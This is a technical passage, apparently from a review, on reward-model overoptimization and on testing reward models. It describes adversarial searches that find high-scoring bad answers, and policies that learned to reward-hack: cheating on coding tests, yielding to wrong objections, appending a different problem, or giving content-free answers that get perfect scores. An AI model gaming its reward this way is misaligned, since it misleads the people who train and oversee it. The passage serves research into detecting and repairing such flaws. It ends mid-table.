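Gao and colleagues explain the two constants using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. *Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise, as in the pure-noise example, and it accounts for the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward. If it were the only problem, $\beta$ would be zero and there would be no turning point. *Causal* Goodhart produces a similar graph. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting long answers then raises the score without making the answers more informative.

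*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will probably keep rewarding length in far longer answers, where extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the fall in real quality, and so of $\beta$, but they didn't test it by looking at which answers the reward models overrated.

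If they are right, training a new reward model from time to time on the policy's latest answers should postpone the fall. They calculate that if $k$ reward models each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

which moves the turning point from $d^\star$ to $k\,d^\star$. The loss to noise stays the same. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't change from one reward model to the next and that the distances $d$ simply add up, and both assumptions need testing.

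The classification also includes *adversarial* Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas may no longer hold for policies that can. This caveat is more serious now than in 2022 because current policies are far more capable than GPT-3.

Kwa and colleagues arrive at a similar explanation of the fall from another direction. Since light-tailed errors can't cause it when they are independent of quality, and real reward models looked light-tailed, they conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. One of their examples shows how subtle this dependence can be. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores good and bad answers exactly right. To mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, it adds noise with a standard deviation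 of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so a check for bias would find nothing. Yet the highest-scoring third of answers has an average quality of 0.74, while the highest-scoring 3% averages only 0.31, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers with lucky noise. (Under extreme selection the average creeps back up towards 1, the best that a mediocre answer can be. The paper gives this limit as 0.)

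### When no KL distance is safe

A KL budget is useful only if a policy must move some distance from its starting point before it can exploit the reward model. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them at almost no KL distance. Suppose the chance of an answer scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy could give such an answer one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 1.5, or 1.7 standard deviations, at a KL distance of only 0.013 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, the same gain in standard deviations would require at least 1.5 nats.

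The policy could get the same gain at an even shorter KL distance by choosing rarer answers with higher scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution and every KL budget, however small.

Real reward models may not allow this. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. The best string they found was very improbable under the starting policy. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the starting policy and gain about 0.02 in reward. This exploit is no threat, though a better search might find one that raises reward with less divergence.

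Limiting a different measure of distance would give more protection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient from the best-of-n discussion above. The policy that gives a one-in-a-billion answer one time in a thousand is 0.013 nats from its start in KL distance but 6.9 nats in order-2 Rényi divergence. The paper proves that a Rényi limit keeps the expected proxy reward bounded even when the tails are heavy. In its experiments, the limit also kept proxy and gold reward in better agreement than a KL penalty did.

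### Why a budget doesn't transfer between optimizers

KL distance measures how much a policy has changed, whether or not the change is related to the reward. Suppose a policy used to open one answer in twenty with a certain phrase and learns to open every answer with it. The policy is now 3 nats from its starting point, but its answers may be exactly as good as before. Gao and colleagues add that a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding very little KL distance.

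Optimizers differ in how much of this incidental change they cause. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared both with the best that any method could do. For a given KL distance, the policy with the highest expected reward is the *tilted* policy

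$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ allows more distance. They estimated its reward for a 1-billion-parameter model that writes summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer safely. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to this limit at every distance. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

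A developer who measures a turning point of 6 nats with best-of-n and then stops a PPO run at 6 nats will therefore probably stop much too early. Applying a reinforcement learning result to best-of-n is more dangerous. If quality is still rising at 10 nats in a reinforcement learning run, that does not show that best-of-60,000 is safe, even though it is also about 10 nats from the initial policy.

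Testers can use the tilted policy to draw another curve with almost no extra computation. They take the pool of scored answers from a best-of-n test, weight each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and average the gold rewards with these weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that under 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, though small values of $\lambda$ needed more. The curve shows where gold reward would begin to fall if reinforcement learning worked perfectly, but real training runs may follow a very different path. The curve's KL distance can't exceed the logarithm of the pool's size, which is 9 nats for 8,192 answers.

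A KL budget measured on one policy may not hold for another, even with the same optimizer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies of three sizes with a method that rewards varied output and doesn't penalize distance from the starting policy. At similar KL distances, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion ones had not collapsed. The middle size did worst, so the difference looks more like instability in particular runs than an effect of size. Size did matter in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, where the 1-billion-parameter policy showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. But under DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model too. Gao and colleagues varied only the policy, and their result may still hold for that case.

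Proxy reward is a better scale than KL distance for comparing optimizers, because they all optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward later peaked higher.

However, a KL penalty can make proxy reward a misleading guide to real quality. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but left the gold reward unchanged. KL distance is therefore the better guide when runs differ only in their penalty, but proxy reward is still better for comparing different optimizers.

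### Setting the budget from the amount of data

Choosing a KL budget before measuring any curve would be useful, and the number of comparisons used to train the reward model is an obvious basis for it. Gao and colleagues found no clean relationship between the amount of data and their two constants. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026).

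Their argument treats optimization as choosing from a large collection of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, a fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, so it contains information about at most $2pM$ relevant ones on average. The most that anyone could do with it is find the best of those, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. Separately, no policy within a KL distance of $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these limits give

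$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

They also show that a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit with well-chosen comparisons. The square root depends on rewards being normally distributed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the tilted policy's gain that holds for any reward distribution and reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ when rewards are normal.

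They advise letting the budget $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget could rise by about 2.3 nats. The rule is less helpful for choosing the first budget, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm in the formula is 13.3 if every answer is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 if one in a thousand is.

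To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3.3 and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, optimized against each proxy by best-of-n and by tilting, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

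The results clearly show that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but the evidence for the square root is less decisive. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the preferences contained random errors. For the two larger proxies and error-free preferences, the square root fitted significantly better.

The evidence for the advice on $K$ is weaker. In the theory, the proxy reward of an answer is its average gold reward given the data, so expected proxy and gold reward are equal under every policy. Gold reward levels off but never falls, so a budget that is too large wastes effort but does no harm. Trained reward models have no such guarantee, and gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The new fit can't show whether it falls here, because it uses only the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192,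 or about 8 nats, and would be equally good whether gold reward fell afterwards or stayed level. It also leaves out the distance at which each peak occurred. Plotting those distances against $\log M$ would test the advice directly.

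## How does adversarial search find bad answers with high scores?

Best-of-n curves and turning points describe the typical failures a policy reaches as its answers move towards higher scores. A tester can search directly for the worst failures, using the reward model's score to decide what to try next. Suppose an exploit needs ten unusual word choices, each of which the policy makes one time in a hundred. Sampling whole answers produces all ten once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If each choice raises the score a little on its own, a search that keeps every improvement needs only about a thousand attempts.

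A high score alone doesn't make an answer an exploit, because the answer might be good. The tester also needs some reason to believe that the finds are bad, and without human raters this is the harder half of the problem. The main kinds of search handle it differently. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.)

| Search | What it can change | What it needs from the reward model | Why the find should be bad |
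|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to an existing answer | Characters, words or an added sentence | Scores | It began as an answer that raters rejected, or the edit itself is junk |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Any token | Weights | It began as a rejected answer |
| Decoding steered by the score | The whole answer, token by token | Scores of unfinished answers | A policy trained to write bad answers proposes the tokens |
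| A policy trained to attack | The whole answer | Scores for many thousands of answers | A second model rates it as bad |

### Editing a rejected answer

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of edit under the same conditions. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three rejected ones, and used only prompts on which every reward model tested ranked the good answer first. They edited each rejected answer until it outscored the good one, for up to 512 steps. At each step they kept the 16 best versions and tried 16 new edits of each, so a full search scored about 130,000 versions.

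Crude edits duplicate, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's weights to estimate which replacement token would raise the score most. Fill-in swaps take replacements from another language model, which predicts hidden words from the context and so keeps the text more natural. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model before and after *adversarial training*, which here means training on a mixture of such attacks. Each failure counts as 512 steps in the average number of steps.

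| Edit | Success before | Steps before | Success after | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Fill-in swaps | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |

Access to the weights gave almost no advantage, so a tester who can only query a reward model for scores can still attack it effectively. Success rates depend heavily on the search budget, and Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget makes reward models look more robust than they are. The number of steps an attack needs to succeed is therefore a better basis for comparing two models than the success rate.

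Some of the successful fill-in edits may be real improvements. An edit counts as a success when the rejected answer outscores the good one, even if the rejected answer is no longer bad. A model that fills in plausible words could replace a wrong date with the right one, and 49 swaps may change an answer a great deal. Real improvements would also help explain why adversarial training hardly reduced these successes.

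Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer avoids this problem, because the sentence is certain to be irrelevant. The insertion raised the score in only 2.3% of cases before adversarial training and 0.03% after.

Training against one kind of edit gave poor protection against others. Training only on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps to 68.3%, but fill-in swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Finding few bad answers with one kind of search therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe.

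A tester can score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Ten leading reward models ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. Even the smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so they used gradient-guided search for longer answers. They also examined the lowest-ranked tokens, which a search for high scores alone would have missed, and found that the models systematically undervalued mentions of some identity groups.

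### Steering a policy's choice of words

Edits stay close to an existing answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead write a new answer from scratch, with a method they call REFORM. To get bad answers, they train a policy on human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it learns to write what raters disliked. At each position $i$ they take this policy's five most likely next tokens and choose

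$$y_i = \arg\max_{v}\big[\,r(x, y_{<i}v) + \alpha\log\pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})\,\big]$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $v$ is a candidate token, $\pi^-$ is the policy trained on reversed labels, and $\alpha$ is a weight that keeps the text fluent. The reward model was trained on finished answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

The same method can find good answers that the reward model underrates, by using an ordinary policy and searching for the lowest score instead of the highest. In one example, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while an answer describing how to carry out the attack scored 2.1. Training against this reward model could teach a policy to avoid refusing.

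REFORM was clearly better than random changes at finding good answers that the reward model underrated. At finding overrated bad answers, the exploits discussed here, it did about as well as random changes or prompting another model for variants. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens instead of five uncovered more of these exploits but made the text less readable. The weaknesses also differed between reward models. Pathmanathan and Huang found one involving several languages in models built on Qwen but not in those built on Mistral.

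They then used the bad answers they found to repair the reward model. They generated variants of the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently, added the variants it misranked to the training data with the correct labels, and trained a new reward model from scratch. On one dataset, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average in tests with padded, misspelled, repetitive and oddly capitalized text, though it got slightly worse for capitalization. The published examples of answers found by REFORM also include padding, misspelling and odd capitals, so these tests show little about unfamiliar kinds of exploit.

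The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (about three answers out of 512) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (about nine). But it required retraining the model from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing reward model further on only the answers the search had found, its accuracy on the second dataset dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

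### Training a policy to attack

The most flexible search trains a policy whose whole purpose is to find exploits. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It uses a second reward model as evidence that an answer is bad. With $r_1$ for the score from the model under attack and $r_2$ for the score from the second model, the adversary's reward is

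$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x) \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a penalty large enough that the second case is always worse. The adversary therefore looks for answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores as low as possible.

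Maximizing the difference between the two models' scores would not work as well. Suppose one answer scores 4 from the target and 1 from the second model, and another scores 1 and −1.5. The difference is larger for the first answer, but both models score it above average. With $\lambda = 10$, a typical value in the experiments, the first answer gets −6 and the second gets 16. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to 16%.

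One experiment tested whether disagreement between reward models marks bad answers. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and two 8-billion-parameter proxies trained on its preferences, differing only in the order of the training data. Disagreement between the proxies had almost no correlation with gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the adversary's answers (−0.70). Large disagreement is a good warning sign, but small differences in disagreement carry almost no information about answer quality.

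They then attacked three leading reward models, one from Skywork and two from Nvidia, where most of the researchers work. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. They compared the adversary with a policy trained only on the reward model's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

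| Reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. Exploits for one model worked weakly, if at all, on the others.

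In the middle row, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that these attacks may also mislead a language model acting as judge. The judge and the reward model under attack are both Llama models, so they may well share the weakness. With Llama 405B as the only judge, this reward model would have seemed by far the most robust of the three.

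Adv-RM has the same problem with its second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an exploit that both models overrate, because the models don't disagree about it. Their formula even penalizes such exploits. If both models give a flattering but wrong answer a score of 3, the adversary's score is 3 − 30 = −27, far less than for a dull answer that both models score near zero. Using a second model from another developer should reduce this shared error but probably not remove it.

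### What retraining on the finds achieved

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, though the model may still have had exploits that a different kind of search could find.

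The stronger evidence comes from training policies on the repaired model. Judges found that these policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, however, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality no longer fell much after the peak. The repair would therefore make training a good deal safer, but mainly for developers who can't already locate the peak and stop there.

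The two rounds tripled the computation for the whole process, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 of the adversary's answers made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar to each other.

### A Hacker and an Auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a classifier called the Auditor. The attacking policy, called the Hacker, trains against one frozen reward model. The Auditor uses that model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a high-scoring answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a multiple of $\log A$, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor misses. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers.

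To pick examples of exploits for the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues compare the Hacker's answer with the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. The difference between the preferred and rejected answers' activations gives a direction that should correspond to real improvement. The Hacker's answer is suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer but its activations differ from the rejected answer's in some other direction.

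In a second stage, they train a new policy and multiply its reward by a power of $A$, so that suspected exploits get almost no reward. Scores must not be negative, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Gave in to a user's wrong objection | Average length in tokens | Cheated on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
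| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model repaired with the Hacker's finds | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Repair with the examples the Hacker found worked somewhat better than repair with Adv-RM's examples, although the latter still removed a large part of each problem. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to errors that its two reward models share because they learned from the same data. This explanation fits the formula above.

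The activations seem to contain information that the score leaves out. On 500 good answers and 500 exploits with nearly equal scores, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, judging from the text alone, gave 0.78 and 0.34. But an Auditor can only use distinctions that the reward model has learned to represent, and it generalizes unevenly. Auditors trained on either flattery or excessive length detected the other fairly well, but they were not much better than chance at detecting cheating on code, and Auditors trained on cheating on code were not much better than chance at detecting the other two.

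### Would ordinary training find the same exploits?

A successful search proves that an exploit exists. Training can find that exploit only if the policy can reach it and it scores higher than the answers the policy already gives.

A language model is unlikely to produce unnatural text when sampled. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which studies short token strings that flip a judge's verdict, compared strings from gradient-guided search with strings sampled from a language model's own predictions. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token, was a million or more for the gradient-guided strings and 100 or less for the sampled ones. A three-token string has a probability of $10^{-18}$ at a perplexity of a million and $10^{-6}$ at a perplexity of 100.

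Pathmanathan and Huang argue that optimization will not lead a policy to odd answers that its starting policy doesn't produce, because a KL penalty or the sampling itself prevents this. Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on its strength. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, perfect training would produce the tilted policy described earlier, which multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If an exploit scores 2 points above ordinary answers and $\lambda$ is 0.1, its probability relative to theirs grows by a factor of about 500 million. A string with a starting probability of one in a million would then dominate the policy's output, while one at $10^{-18}$ would stay negligible. With $\lambda = 0.04$, even the second string would dominate in theory, but in practice a training run would never sample it.

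An exploit can also be harder to find if a policy must pass through low-scoring answers to reach it. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers every time, but only after training. Before that, their attacking policy's scrambled output averaged −18 and beat GPT-5's answers about 1% of the time, and random tokens averaged −3. Because its output was scrambled, the attacking policy started with gibberish, where any improvement was rewarded. An ordinary policy starts with sensible answers, and its scores would have to fall much lower before it reached the gibberish that scores well. In a variant of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer averaged only about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30, so a brief lapse into this kind of gibberish would not be rewarded.

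Adv-RM's adversary was an 8-billion-parameter policy trained for about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. It found bad answers that repeat the prompt or leave out punctuation, which an ordinary policy could easily produce too. But Adv-RM's formula only requires a bad answer to score above average, and ordinary training doesn't push a policy toward such an answer if it already produces higher-scoring ones. That may be why ordinary training, even well past its best point, mostly led to good answers with quirks such as too much formatting.

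Evidence from repaired reward models is also mixed. Tamber and colleagues trained one policy on an ordinary reward model and another on an adversarially trained one, and a judge compared their answers. With a weak KL penalty, the policy from the adversarially trained model won 46% of comparisons and lost 43%. With a penalty twice as strong, it won 46% and lost 40%. If the benefit came mainly from blocking exploits, it should be larger with the weak penalty, which leaves the policy freer to find them.

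Yet ordinary training finds some exploits without help. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, plain PPO doubled how often the policy gave in to wrong objections and raised cheating on code from 4% to 57%. Before PPO, the policy already did both some of the time, so training only had to make existing behaviors more common.

Longer training and stronger policies can probably reach more exploits in readable text, because a capable policy can write in almost any style. They are less likely to reach gibberish, since a stronger policy usually gives it even less probability and would have to give up better ordinary answers to produce it. Exploits can also spread from one task to another. A Hacker trained only on cheating at code gave in to wrong objections 59% of the time, up from 36%, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. Training only on giving in raised cheating on code from 4% to 28%.

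A tester can sort the answers that the search finds with two measurements that take little compute. One is the answer's probability under the starting policy, which Kwa and colleagues used to dismiss their best string against Starling. The other is the difference between its score and the scores of the policy's best ordinary answers. A readable exploit that is fairly probable and scores higher than those ordinary answers is worth repairing before training begins. An improbable exploit may still matter if a series of small, rewarded steps leads to it, and neither measurement can detect such a path.

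## What does a trial training run show that cheaper tests miss?

Best-of-n sampling can miss an exploit that a policy reaches through small, rewarded steps, and adversarial search doesn't show whether training would reach it. A training run follows those steps, so the most direct test of a reward model is to train a small policy on it and measure how the policy's answers change. In a *solo run*, one frozen reward model is the only source of reward.

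### Setting up a solo run

The experiments below suggest a protocol with five steps:

1. Freeze everything that determines the score, including a judge's prompt and any format checks, and make that score the only reward.
2. Remove the KL penalty or make it very small.
3. Every 20 to 25 training steps, collect answers to a fixed set of prompts that the policy doesn't train on. Record their proxy reward, gold reward, length and KL distance, and save the text.
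4. Choose the number of training steps in advance, so that healthy-looking curves don't end the run early.
5. Repeat the run with several random seeds.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give a good example of the third step. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions. The proxy judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much, so they used it only every 20 training steps. For an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, gold reward peaked at 31.2% of the available points around step 240 and then declined, while proxy reward kept rising to 72%.

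The researchers deliberately ignore the size of the gap between the two judges, because a constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that the gold judge's errors may change as the policy's style changes.

The tester uses these records to identify the onset of exploitation, the peak of gold reward and the exploit itself. The onset is the step at which an exploit becomes common, though any threshold for "common" is a convention. The peak is easy to overestimate. If 30 checkpoints each have an independent standard error of one point, the best checkpoint on a flat curve will be about two points above the true level. On science questions, gold reward fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4% over steps 400 to 600, far more than noise could explain. On medical questions, it fell from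 31.2% to 28.2%, which noise could partly explain.

### Edits, token search and training compared

Tiwari and colleagues put three *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution from 0 to 1, under three kinds of pressure. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so a whole solution gets the score of its last step. The Qwen model checks for errors, so it gives a whole solution the score of its worst step.

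They began with controlled edits to existing solutions. Harmless changes of wording, length or order moved the average score by at most 0.04. Edits that broke the logic had these average effects:

| Edit | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
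| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

On these averages the Qwen model looks better, except that its score hardly depends on whether there is a question at all. (The paper's text describes Skywork as the model that reliably penalizes an unrelated question, with scores typically falling by 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with its average of −0.20.)

Tiwari and colleagues next used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight faulty solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. To see whether the tokens worked on other problems, they added them to eight faulty solutions from AIME 2025. Skywork-1.5B's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92 with 100 tokens, which were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". Skywork-7B's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen-7B's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

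Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using one process reward model at a time. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4% because the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which got a perfect score because it contained no error.

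For Skywork-1.5B, the token search and the training run gave the same result. Qwen-7B, the only model that went through all three tests, did well on most of the edits and withstood the token search, but failed completely in training. This is probably because the search could only add text to solutions that already contained a wrong step, while the policy could leave out the steps altogether. The search was also weak, ending at an average score of 0.44 on the solutions it was optimizing, which scored 0.66 with nothing added.

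The edits had shown that the score barely depends on the question, which was a clue that sentences suited to any question would go unpenalized. But they also misleadingly suggested that style matters little, since rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork-7B's average score by only 0.02. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions by the policy trained on Skywork-1.5B, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The more likely explanation for the larger drop is that training had found wordings that ordinary solutions don't contain, though the two Skywork models also differ in size. The other 57% of the gain doesn't indicate better mathematics either, given how few answers were correct during training.

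These runs are a harsh test because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size. Training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, so the reward could hardly rise except through exploits. The same reward models might do better with easier problems or a stronger policy. Tiwari and colleagues also report no KL setting or repeated runs, so the speed of the collapse may not be typical.

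### A collapse after 400 steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a stronger policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, with a very small KL penalty. They trained three 14-billion-parameter judges. One gives only a verdict on the whole solution, one also marks each step as correct or incorrect, and one explains each mark before giving it.

All three judges failed. With both step-marking judges, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. With the verdict-only judge, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one that it could already solve. In one example, it answered a question about a morning walk incorrectly, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received a reward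 of 1.0.

The verdict-only judge would have passed a 300-step run and looked like the safest of the three. Average rewards give poor early warning because an exploit can spread for a long time before it affects them. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.05, and the policy starts out producing it once in a million answers. After 190 steps, it appears in only 1% of answers, and the average reward has barely changed. After another 95 steps, it appears in half of them. Reading the highest-scoring answers at each checkpoint would reveal the exploit sooner than either reward curve.

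Rahman and colleagues fixed the problem with simple format checks, giving no reward to a response with more than one final answer or with any text after the answer. With these checks, the judge that explains its marks raised the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. So a failed solo run doesn't mean that a reward model is useless, and it often shows what to fix. The format checks also belong in the test, since a result obtained without them is weak evidence about training with them.

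Only training showed which judge was most useful. On a benchmark of finding errors in solutions, the judge that marks steps without explanation scored slightly higher than the one that explains, 67.5 against 65.7. But when the judges were used as rewards, with the format checks in place, the one that explains led to higher accuracy on three sets of test problems, 41.1% against 34.0%.

Rahman and colleagues also found exploits caused by how they combined the scores for individual steps. When 40% of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy padded its solutions with trivial ones, and one problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. When a different formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, the policy packed whole solutions into one step. Testing a judge on fixed solutions would not reveal either exploit, because neither arises until a policy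 can choose how many steps to write.

### Biases planted in a judge

In an ordinary solo run, nobody knows how many exploits there are to find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the flaws themselves, in an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores an answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains one chosen feature, such as self-praise. The sum is the proxy reward, and the first judge's score alone is the gold reward.

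The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), with one of four planted biases in each run. They defined the onset as the point where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

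| Prompts | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
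| VerInstruct | Friendly closing | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | Never | – |

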